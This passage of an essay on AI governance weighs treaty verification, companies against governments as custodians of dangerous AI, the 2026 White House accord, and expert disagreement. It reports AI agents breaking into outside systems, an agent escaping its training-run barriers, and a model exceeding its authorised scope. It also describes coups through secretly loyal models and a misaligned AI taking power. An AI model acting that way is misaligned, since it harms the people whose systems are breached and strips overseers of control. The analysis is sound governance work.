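The best argument against a partial agreement is that it may restrain only open societies. Suppose journalists and whistleblowers have an 80 per cent chance of exposing their government's cheating in an open society, but only a 30 per cent chance in a closed one. With G at 3 and S at 4, the chance of exposure, q, must exceed 43 per cent to deter cheating, so the agreement deters the open society but not the closed one. If cheating could bring a decisive advantage, that could be worse than having no agreement.

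False confidence would increase the damage, because a government that mistakes a clean report for proof of compliance might neglect its cyber defences or stop looking for secret sites. In the earlier example with the weaker inspections, there was still a one-in-three chance that the rival was cheating after a clean report.

False accusations are a danger too, and they multiply as inspectors search for smaller clusters. A country may have a million ordinary businesses that use about as much power as 100 AI chips. If a method wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would produce 10,000 false alarms. MIRI's draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year, so checking them all would take 500 years.

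Governments have acted on mistaken suspicions. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton treaty limit on underground tests. American analysts had tended to overestimate the explosions because the rock at the Soviet test site transmitted shock waves better than the rock in Nevada. In 1988, each country measured a test at the other's site, which helped both to ratify the treaty two years later. The outcome was much worse in Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons it suspected Iraq was hiding. UN inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the invaders found no stockpiles.

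### Promises that survive weak verification

The deterrence condition suggests that states are likely to keep a weakly verified promise if breaking it secretly would gain them little. They may also keep one that they could break only with a large, slow project that others would notice. Promises to do something are generally easier to verify than promises not to, because a state can show a test result but cannot show that it has no secret laboratory.

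The ratings below are judgements based on these tests.

| Promise | Gain from breaking it secretly | What others can check today | Likely result with weak verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange testing methods | Small | Whether the methods work | States mostly keep it |
| Warn of serious incidents | Small to moderate | Incidents that spread abroad | Warnings come, but some come late |
| Announce very large training runs | Moderate | Large data centres and chip purchases | States keep it if neither expects a decisive lead |
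| Keep named data centres switched off | Large | Power use and idle chips | It holds at those sites, but not elsewhere |
| Train nothing above a low limit anywhere | Very large | Large sites | It weakens as dangerous training needs fewer chips |
| Do no research towards superintelligence | Very large | Little beyond what staff reveal | Only states that fear superintelligence keep it |
| Keep humans in control of military AI | Large in wartime | Almost nothing | It sets a norm that commanders can break unseen |

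To keep a promise to warn, a government also has to know that an incident has happened. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovene article, notes that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The main US agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several agencies share oversight, and some lack technical staff. If a warning never came, the other government could not tell whether its rival had hidden the incident or never heard of it. Domestic reporting rules, which Triolo considers necessary for the channel to work, would make a missing warning easier to interpret.

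Daley considers an agreement to announce large training runs more plausible than a cap, because both countries could keep developing AI while reducing the chance of a surprise. But he expects the leading country to refuse if it believes its lead would become a lasting monopoly, since announcing a run would give its rival time to respond. Better sensors would not overcome a refusal motivated by the value of that monopoly.

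## Should governments or companies be trusted with the most dangerous AI?

Even under a strict treaty, someone has to hold the most capable AI systems and decide who may use them. Private companies do this today. A government could take over, as the United States did with nuclear weapons in the 1940s, or companies and several governments could share the job. Someone who trusts companies expects less harm without an agreement (a lower D), and someone who trusts governments expects less harm from enforcing one (a lower H).

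It is easy to compare one custodian's record with the other's promises. Asking the same five questions about both helps to avoid this:

- **Incentives:** Does the custodian gain by being careful?
- **Technical competence:** Can it recognise a dangerous system and contain it?
- **Openness:** Does it tell others promptly when something goes wrong?
- **Accountability:** Can the people at risk sue it, replace it or vote it out?
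- **Capacity for abuse:** How much harm could it do if it used AI against other people?

### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their AI work in 2026, even though this set them back somewhat. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, another agent got past the barriers around a training run. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models until it had added safeguards. It also gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters said had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, for several weeks.

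So companies can stop without an order from a government. But these pauses followed failures, and each company decided when to resume. They are little evidence of what a company would do if stopping meant losing its lead. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That may be sensible if less careful rivals would take the lead, but it means outsiders can't count on a pause when competition is closest.

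The companies have been less reliable about disclosing failures. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI learned of the breach in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later OpenAI published a list of incidents with its own reporting protocol and left this one out. It has since apologised.

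OpenAI agents had also got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. According to Görgen, OpenAI never noticed the intrusions, and Transluce, an independent research lab, discovered them. A duty to report incidents would have helped with Medicare but not here, because a company cannot report intrusions it has not noticed.

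Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April, and reported a fourth case in September. Some organisations never noticed that the two companies' models had broken in, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The public therefore knows about some incidents only because a company looked for them and admitted them. That counts in the companies' favour, but it also makes the number of undisclosed cases impossible to judge.

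These failures don't all come from a lack of skill. Görgen relays a *New York Times* report that months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI employees had warned that the company was not monitoring its new models adequately during tests. Managers told them the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If that account is right, the company had employees who could see the problem and an incentive to overrule them.

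### What governments did with nuclear weapons and surveillance

Governments have held nuclear weapons for 81 years, and none has exploded by accident or without authorisation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined how close the United States came to such an explosion. He tested two theories against the American record. According to the first, an organisation can run a hazardous technology almost without accidents if it puts safety first, trains constantly and installs backups. According to the second, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, small faults in complicated, fast-moving systems will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan found that Perrow's theory fitted the record better.

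In one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an alarm system meant to make nuclear weapons safer created a danger itself. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead rang the alarm that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped the planes on the runway.

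There were other near misses. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of the steps towards exploding before a single switch stopped it. In 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a full-scale Soviet attack. In 2007 an air force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads across the country, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours.

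Eighty-one years without an accidental nuclear explosion is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Even if the chance of an explosion had been 3.6 per cent every year, the world would have had about a one in twenty chance of getting through that period without one. Governments also kept many near misses secret for years or decades, longer than OpenAI's delay over Medicare.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also makes governments look like better custodians of AI than they would be. A warhead can sit in a bunker, while an AI model is useful only when it runs, often connected to other computers. And governments employed or contracted the people who understood the bomb, whereas most AI specialists work for private companies.

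With surveillance, the danger came from the government agency entrusted with the power. From 2006 the US National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. A secret court approved the programme, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents in 2013. Three months earlier the director of national intelligence had told the Senate that the agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not allow the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

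The American correction came after nine years. In Xinjiang, Human Rights Watch documented a police platform that combined data from cameras, phones and checkpoints to pick out people for investigation and sometimes detention. No independent court could stop it. Governments therefore differ as custodians of dangerous AI, and an international regime that includes the leading AI powers would have to include both those with independent checks and those without.

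### The White House accord

The US government has mostly left companies in charge of AI, though it has moved towards reviewing new models before release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), a draft of the order gave the government 90 days to examine a model. Trump delayed signing after industry objected, and the version he signed in June allowed 30 days.

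On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they don't break into outside systems.
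2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. On 3 December they agreed with the government on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date.

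Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it also has no penalties for a breach and no agency to supervise compliance. The accord does not define who qualifies as an independent auditor or what the auditor must test, and companies need not publish the results. A company may therefore choose and pay its own auditor, then tell the public that it passed.

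A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks made a narrower complaint in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories write that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The official would strike both words from any agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The companies use the firmer "will" only where they promise to meet.

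Other critics objected to what the companies left out. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said that the companies could define safety on their own terms, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, pointed out that the pledge omitted the slower pace that several signatories had supported two weeks earlier.

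The accord's defenders see the missing detail as an advantage. Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). National Law Review adds that a duty to have working, tested controls may stay useful longer than rules on how to build a model, because the technology changes fast.

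The accord is also partly enforceable, according to Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Once a company makes a public promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, may be able to punish it for breaking its word. But a regulator needs a definite promise to enforce, and "we believe each company should" is hardly definite. The December dates may be more useful, because anyone with access to the company's records can check whether it hired an auditor by the end of the month.

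Cato also worries that the accord's vagueness, which lets companies go easy on themselves, lets officials act arbitrarily. The accord sets no limit on how officials may punish a company they consider unsafe, so they could use export controls to keep its models off the market without proving anything. Cato cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

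### Both custodians on the same tests

The entries below are judgements based on these records.

| Test | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Sales and rivals reward speed, while lawsuits and scandals reward care | Foreign rivals reward speed, while blame for a disaster rewards care |
| Technical competence | High, though their barriers have failed repeatedly | Long experience of guarding weapons, but few AI specialists |
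| Openness | Mixed, with some prompt disclosures and some late or missing ones | Poor in security matters, where secrecy is often lawful |
| Accountability | To shareholders, customers and courts | To voters and courts in democracies, and to few outsiders elsewhere |
| Capacity for abuse | Limited today, but it grows with the power of their models | Already large, because they command police and armies |

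Whether governments or companies are the better custodians depends on which danger a person has in mind. Someone who mainly fears an accident will care most about competence and incentives, and may prefer companies under pressure to be careful. The last two rows will matter more to someone who fears tyranny, because governments have more power to abuse, though democracies also have more ways to remove an abuser.

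Neither governments nor companies answer to everyone at risk from the most dangerous AI. Australian patients could not vote for the American officials who chose not to regulate OpenAI, and they had no say over its board. This is a reason for some international arrangement even if every government and company is well run by its own standards.

### Seizing power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the capacity for abuse most closely in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Their starting point is that a coup has always needed many people. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to turn up for work, and enough of them can refuse. AI that could replace them would remove this protection. The analysis identifies three ways this might happen:

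- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI project trains a model to serve that person while it appears to serve everyone. Other institutions then install it, perhaps in military robots, and it acts later.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design to gain power until nobody can resist.

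A president is better placed to take the first route and a company executive the second, while either could take the third. The argument therefore gives no reason to move AI from one to the other without further checks. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a small example of what would be lost if the government owned the only frontier project, since no separate company could refuse.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, test models for secret loyalties, and share strong capabilities among several parties. They also want governments to restrict their own use of AI by law and to buy systems for critical work from more than one supplier.

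A reader of *AI-enabled coups* linked this danger to loss of control. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the task and could not easily have people oversee it, so a misaligned system could take the power for itself. Even if alignment worked and the AI handed power to the plotter, most people would still lose out.

An international regime could make coups harder. Inspectors from several states could test military systems for hidden loyalties and look for undeclared models that a company or government was using internally. A rival government would have a strong motive to raise the alarm, since a ruler with unmatched AI would threaten it too. That motive might be weaker if the ruler used AI only against domestic opponents.

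A global AI regime could also make coups easier. If states allowed only one or two licensed projects, the people running them would have the exclusive access to advanced AI that Davidson and colleagues fear. Inspectors might not be allowed into military projects at all. A leader who wanted to replace the police with AI systems could say that the treaty required such systems for finding illegal chips. A ban on superintelligence would deny everyone the strongest tool for a coup, but only while the ban held, and someone would have to be in charge of enforcing it.

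### Dividing the job

The first step of Amodei's plan, placing outside evaluators in companies, addresses openness most directly. Nautilus reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match Anthropic's commitment to such evaluators. An evaluator with an employee's access might have seen the warnings about OpenAI's tests months before the attack. But companies that grant access voluntarily can also withdraw it or insist on redactions, as Anthropic did with much of the evidence in METR's study of AI research. Evaluators would be a stronger check if they could report serious dangers to a public authority without asking the company first.

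Illinois has made outside audits mandatory for large developers. A legal requirement stops companies from skipping the audit but does not guarantee an honest one. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

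Whether AI auditors would respond the same way is uncertain, because nobody can measure alignment as directly as pollution from a chimney. The experiment still suggests that who picks and pays the auditor matters at least as much as whether there is one. The accord does not specify who would do either. The companies may also write the standards themselves. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, and that its tasks would include rules for reporting incidents.

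Liability works differently, because a court does not need to know in advance which precautions a company should take. A legal nonprofit has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's anti-hacking law. But the threat of damages gives a company reason to take care only up to the amount it can pay, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion considers releasing a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the company can expect to lose only $10 billion, so that is the most it would rationally spend to remove the risk.

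States can also watch one another. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion article in The Tribune, warns that the US-China dialogue could grow from preventing accidents into setting rules for everyone else. It argues that competition for markets will limit such collusion and give countries such as India some bargaining power. It urges them to use that power now to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing do so alone. If more countries took part, the US and China would find it harder to hide a deal to excuse each other, but more governments would hold sensitive information.

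### When people trust neither

In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Thirty per cent wanted to pause powerful AI until someone could assess its safety, 47 per cent wanted to slow it down, 14 per cent favoured the current pace and 5 per cent wanted a faster one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for companies.

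People who distrust companies do not necessarily trust politicians. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Yet about 80 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can disapprove of a president and still trust public institutions, but the poll did not ask directly about that trust. People who want the government to act also may not want a treaty, since 69 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll thought it important to keep competing with China.

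Some people who trust neither governments nor companies want to ban superintelligence, though they still have to trust governments to enforce the ban. Others want many developers to have powerful AI, so that nobody has a monopoly and each can resist the rest. They have to trust that thousands of strangers with powerful models will do less damage than one ruler.

Suppose, for illustration, that each frontier project has a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident. With five projects, the chance of at least one accident is about 9.6 per cent. If competition holds the chance of a coup to 0.2 per cent per project, the total risk of an accident or a coup is about 10.5 per cent. A single project with the same 2 per cent accident risk would be safer only if its leaders had less than about an 8.7 per cent chance of seizing power.

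With 50 such projects, the accident risk alone would be 64 per cent, so a person who accepts the 2 per cent figure has good reason to want few projects or none. If the chance of an accident were 0.1 per cent per project, the risk from 50 projects would be only 5 per cent, and a monopoly could easily be the greater danger. Two people who distrust officials and executives equally may therefore disagree, with one supporting a worldwide ban and the other open release, because the first thinks an accident is 20 times as likely per project as the second does.

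## Which disagreements are about facts and which about values?

A dispute about AI governance is factual if both sides would choose the same policy once they agreed on the probability of every outcome under every policy. Better evidence could settle such a dispute. If they would still choose differently, they disagree about values, such as how bad an outcome is, whose interests count, or what governments may do to people.

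For a dispute to be only about values, the two sides have to agree on more than the chance of extinction. If they differ only over whether other states would cheat on a treaty, for example, their dispute is still factual. In many disputes, the two sides differ in both the probabilities they assign and their values.

The classifications below are judgements based on what each side has said publicly.

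| Dispute | If both sides agreed on every probability | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Does alignment need engineering or new science? (MacAskill and MIRI) | They would mostly agree, but might accept different levels of risk | Mostly factual |
| Would states secretly break a treaty? | They would agree | Factual |
| Could a central agency license AI models well? | They would agree, unless one side objects to licensing itself | Mostly factual |
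| Is a deadly risk worth taking for much longer lives? (Bostrom's models and Häggström) | They would still disagree about future generations and consent | Evaluative |
| Should superintelligence exist even if people could control it? | They would still disagree | Evaluative |
| Is a treaty's risk of tyranny worth taking? (MIRI and Thiel) | They might still disagree about how bad tyranny is | Mixed |
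| Should the United States protect its lead or accept common limits? | They might still disagree about how much foreigners count | Mixed |

The definition of an event can also contain a value judgement. In an expert survey reported by the University of Queensland (2026), "catastrophic" outcomes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked about "existential catastrophe" and counted only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over billions of healthy people would be a catastrophe under the first definition but not the second. Two forecasters using different definitions could therefore expect the same future and report very different probabilities.

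### What experts argue about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several AI models to analyse what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* had said about AI. The models broke each argument into its premises, paired optimists with pessimists, and looked for the claims at the root of each disagreement. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of these claims were about causes and effects, 26 per cent were forecasts, 19 per cent were about present or past facts, and only 11 per cent were about values.

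The dispute between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, is factual by the test above. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Speakers left about 42 per cent of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them and may have missed some disagreements. The guests were also arguing about how dangerous AI is, not about whether to have a treaty. People who agree that extinction is terrible can still disagree about how much freedom to give up to prevent it, so values probably matter more in arguments about treaties than the 11 per cent suggests.

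### Eight weeks of trying to agree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

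The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between them does not show how divided experts were in general.

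Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and debated online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 changed little:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the drop from 25 to 20 per cent was partly due to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after OpenAI released GPT-4.

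The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. Both medians put the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues found that four other questions helped to explain the gap:

- How long will it take AI to become far more capable than humans in every relevant field?
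- How often will AI systems develop goals that might lead to human extinction?
- Would killing every human remain difficult even for an advanced AI?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

All four are factual. The groups' estimates were also much closer over a longer period. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being, the median estimates were 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

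Factual disputes can still be very hard to settle. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together, but one of the best was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The groups began from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theory, while the concerned group started from the many animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

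The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same probabilities and know each other's current estimates cannot disagree about a probability. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that, in practice, people may not start with the same probabilities. Researchers in other fields often fail to persuade each other, even when they work together to resolve a dispute. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of participants in such collaborations said someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said no one's had, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

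We cannot tell from past accuracy which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

The 2023 study records beliefs from before the AI systems and incidents of 2026. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel for the chance that AI would kill more than 10 per cent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate for the years up to 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. Because the panel and the question were different, these figures can't show whether the earlier groups' views have since moved closer together, but they suggest that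 much of the disagreement about danger is about how fast AI will progress.

People can also disagree about the facts and agree on what to do. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high.

### Same probabilities, opposite verdicts

Suppose Carla and Daniel agree that a treaty would lower the chance of extinction from 10 to 7 per cent but raise the chance of a lasting world tyranny from 2 to 6 per cent, with no other important effects. These figures are invented.

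Carla thinks tyranny would be half as bad as extinction, because people would still be alive and the regime might fall one day. For her, the extra 4 points of tyranny are as bad as 2 points of extinction. The treaty prevents 3 points of extinction, so she supports it. Daniel considers the two outcomes equally bad. For him the treaty causes more harm (4) than it prevents (3), so he opposes it.

A better treaty might settle Carla and Daniel's dispute, though no forecast can. Both would support the treaty if its designers could cut the extra risk of tyranny from 4 points to 2, and both would oppose it if the extra risk were 7 points. Their different values lead them to disagree only when the extra risk is between 3 and 6 points.

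Whose lives a person counts may affect how bad they think tyranny is. To someone who counts all future generations, a permanent tyranny could be nearly as bad as extinction, while one that lasted 200 years would be much less serious. Someone who counts only people alive today will care more about what life under the regime would be like. Anyone who thinks permanent servitude is worse than death would consider a cruel enough tyranny worse than extinction.

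### Other questions that forecasts cannot answer

**Present people or all future people.** In the cost-benefit models, this choice can change the best launch date by decades, but how much it matters also depends on facts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if AI progressed rapidly and 85 if it progressed slowly. If AI added only these ten years, rather than the more than a thousand that Bostrom considers, his now-or-never formula would put the highest acceptable extinction risk at 20 per cent instead of 97. Someone who cared only about people alive today could then oppose a launch that would be acceptable in Bostrom's main example.

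People disagree about surveillance partly because they weigh liberty and security differently. Some object to it even if it never leads to tyranny. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle might allow restrictions on AI if evidence made its danger as hard to dispute as the fact that plutonium can be used in a bomb. But someone who thinks it wrong to monitor law-abiding researchers may still object after accepting that the danger is real.

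A defender of AI rules can reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that a company also imposes a controversial belief on everyone when it builds a dangerous system and assumes it is safe. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and most people accept this because the risk is small and they benefit from roads. People disagree about how large a risk must be before it requires consent. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence. But patients who die because a treaty delayed a cure may not have consented either. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will require AI developers to get more consent than the treaty's drafters, although a ban does more than let patients die if it stops others from trying to save them.

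Some people disagree about AI governance because they give different weight to foreigners' interests. Suppose a treaty would reduce Americans' advantage by 3 and benefit everyone else by 10 (invented numbers). An American who counts everyone equally should support it, but one who gives foreigners a fifth of the weight should not, because the foreign benefit then counts as only 2.

Delay would also harm some countries more than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected rapid AI progress to raise growth in advanced economies to 5 per cent a year by 2050, from about 2 per cent recently, with smaller gains in developing ones. But it expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which mostly kill people in poorer countries, to cause 500,000 deaths in 2050 if progress was rapid and 1.65 million if it was slow. A voter in a rich country who considered only compatriots would therefore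 see delay mainly as lost income, while one who counted everyone would also have to consider more than a million additional deaths in 2050.

### The forum dispute over acceleration

Longtermists, who think effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, argue against accelerating AI. They argue from the impersonal standpoint, on which benefits to people alive now can justify very little extra risk of extinction.

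In an online discussion of Bostrom's 2026 models, an opponent of this argument replied that most people are not longtermists and care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. The opponent cited as evidence that birth rates are falling, political debate is nearly always about the living, and demand for cheap fuel keeps outweighing concern about the climate. On this view, a policy that serves people alive today is closer to what the public wants.

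Critics answered that living people do care about humanity's future. Governments make climate policy for decades ahead and plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries. People may care less about their distant descendants than about their children, but that doesn't make them indifferent to whether humanity dies out. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on people alive now than on future generations, whom they often leave with debts.

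Agreeing on the probabilities would not end this dispute, but much of the evidence in it is about what people alive today want, which is a factual question. Surveys could measure how much extra risk of extinction people would accept for a longer life. Falling birth rates are weak evidence about this, because someone can choose to have no children and still want humanity to survive.

The opponent's argument also depends on the claim that policy should follow what most living people want. That is a value judgement, so a survey could not settle it. If everyone alive in 1800 had been indifferent to later generations, they would still have had no right to poison the soil for us.

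### When the remedy shapes the diagnosis

People may doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this in *Solution Aversion* (2014). American participants read a scientific statement about global warming together with a possible remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, 22 per cent of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55 per cent when the remedy relied on the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs. But in an experiment on violent burglaries, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down the problem when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

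The opposite mistake is to overlook a remedy's harms because the problem is frightening. Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues found a similar pattern in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (2000). People who were told that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits tended to judge its risks to be smaller, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. Someone who sees a treaty as humanity's protection might similarly underestimate the chance of abuse.

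These experiments were not about AI, but people in the AI debate can make the same errors. A treaty supporter who believes AI is likely to kill everyone may reasonably accept a 5 per cent risk of tyranny, but would be mistaken to conclude that the risk is therefore only 1 per cent.

People's views of the danger and of the remedy may be linked for reasons other than bias. For example, someone who thinks institutions usually cope well may expect companies to keep AI under control and officials to use their powers responsibly.

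Even moderate bias can make a close decision look easy. Suppose an unbiased calculation finds that an agreement would prevent 2.4 units of harm and cause 2, of which 1.5 come from the risk of tyranny. Someone who dislikes the agreement and halves their estimate of AI's danger will think it prevents only 1.2 units, much less than it causes. Someone who fears AI and halves their estimate of the risk of tyranny will think it causes only 1.25 units, about half of what it prevents.

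## What evidence would change minds?

An observation can settle part of a dispute only if the two sides expected different results beforehand, because a result they both expected gives neither side a reason to change its view.

Suppose Eva thinks it 80 per cent likely that developers will lose control of a very powerful AI system unless states agree on strict rules, and Felix thinks it 10 per cent likely. Then one company's AI agents break into another company's computers. Eva and Felix agree that such a break-in had a 95 per cent chance of happening this year if developers are heading for a loss of control, and a 90 per cent chance if they are not, because careless testing would be enough to cause one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies each person's odds by the ratio of those two chances, which is only about 1.06.

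A better test would be to correct a known fault in AI models, such as lying about results, and see whether it returns in much stronger ones. Suppose both sides think the fault has a 60 per cent chance of returning if developers are heading for a loss of control and a 10 per cent chance if they are not. All these figures are invented.

| | Before | After a break-in | After the fault returns | After the fault stays away |
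|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 80% | 81% | 96% | 64% |
| Felix | 10% | 10.5% | 40% | 5% |

The break-in moves nobody by more than about a point, however dramatic the headlines. The second test could move Felix by 30 points or Eva by 16, but Felix cannot know in advance which way he will move. If he expected the test to make him more worried on average, he should be more worried now. He sees a 15 per cent chance of ending at 40 per cent and an 85 per cent chance of ending at about 5 per cent, which gives a weighted average of about 10 per cent, where he started.

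Mowshowitz criticized people who shortened their timelines in November after METR's study of Anthropic. He asked what they had expected METR to find, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own pace for months. His criticism is fair if they believed the companies. But anyone who suspected the companies of exaggerating had good reason to wait for outside evidence, because a company might boast whether or not its progress was real.

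### Tests for both sides

Useful evidence could show how dangerous it would be to have no agreement, whether an agreement would work, or how much harm it would do. Evidence about whether investment would recover after a pause matters to some opponents of pausing. In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) accepts a moderate risk of extinction but considers never building superintelligence worse. The post argues that AI advances quickly because investors keep spending more, and that developers would struggle to regain this momentum if a pause broke it.

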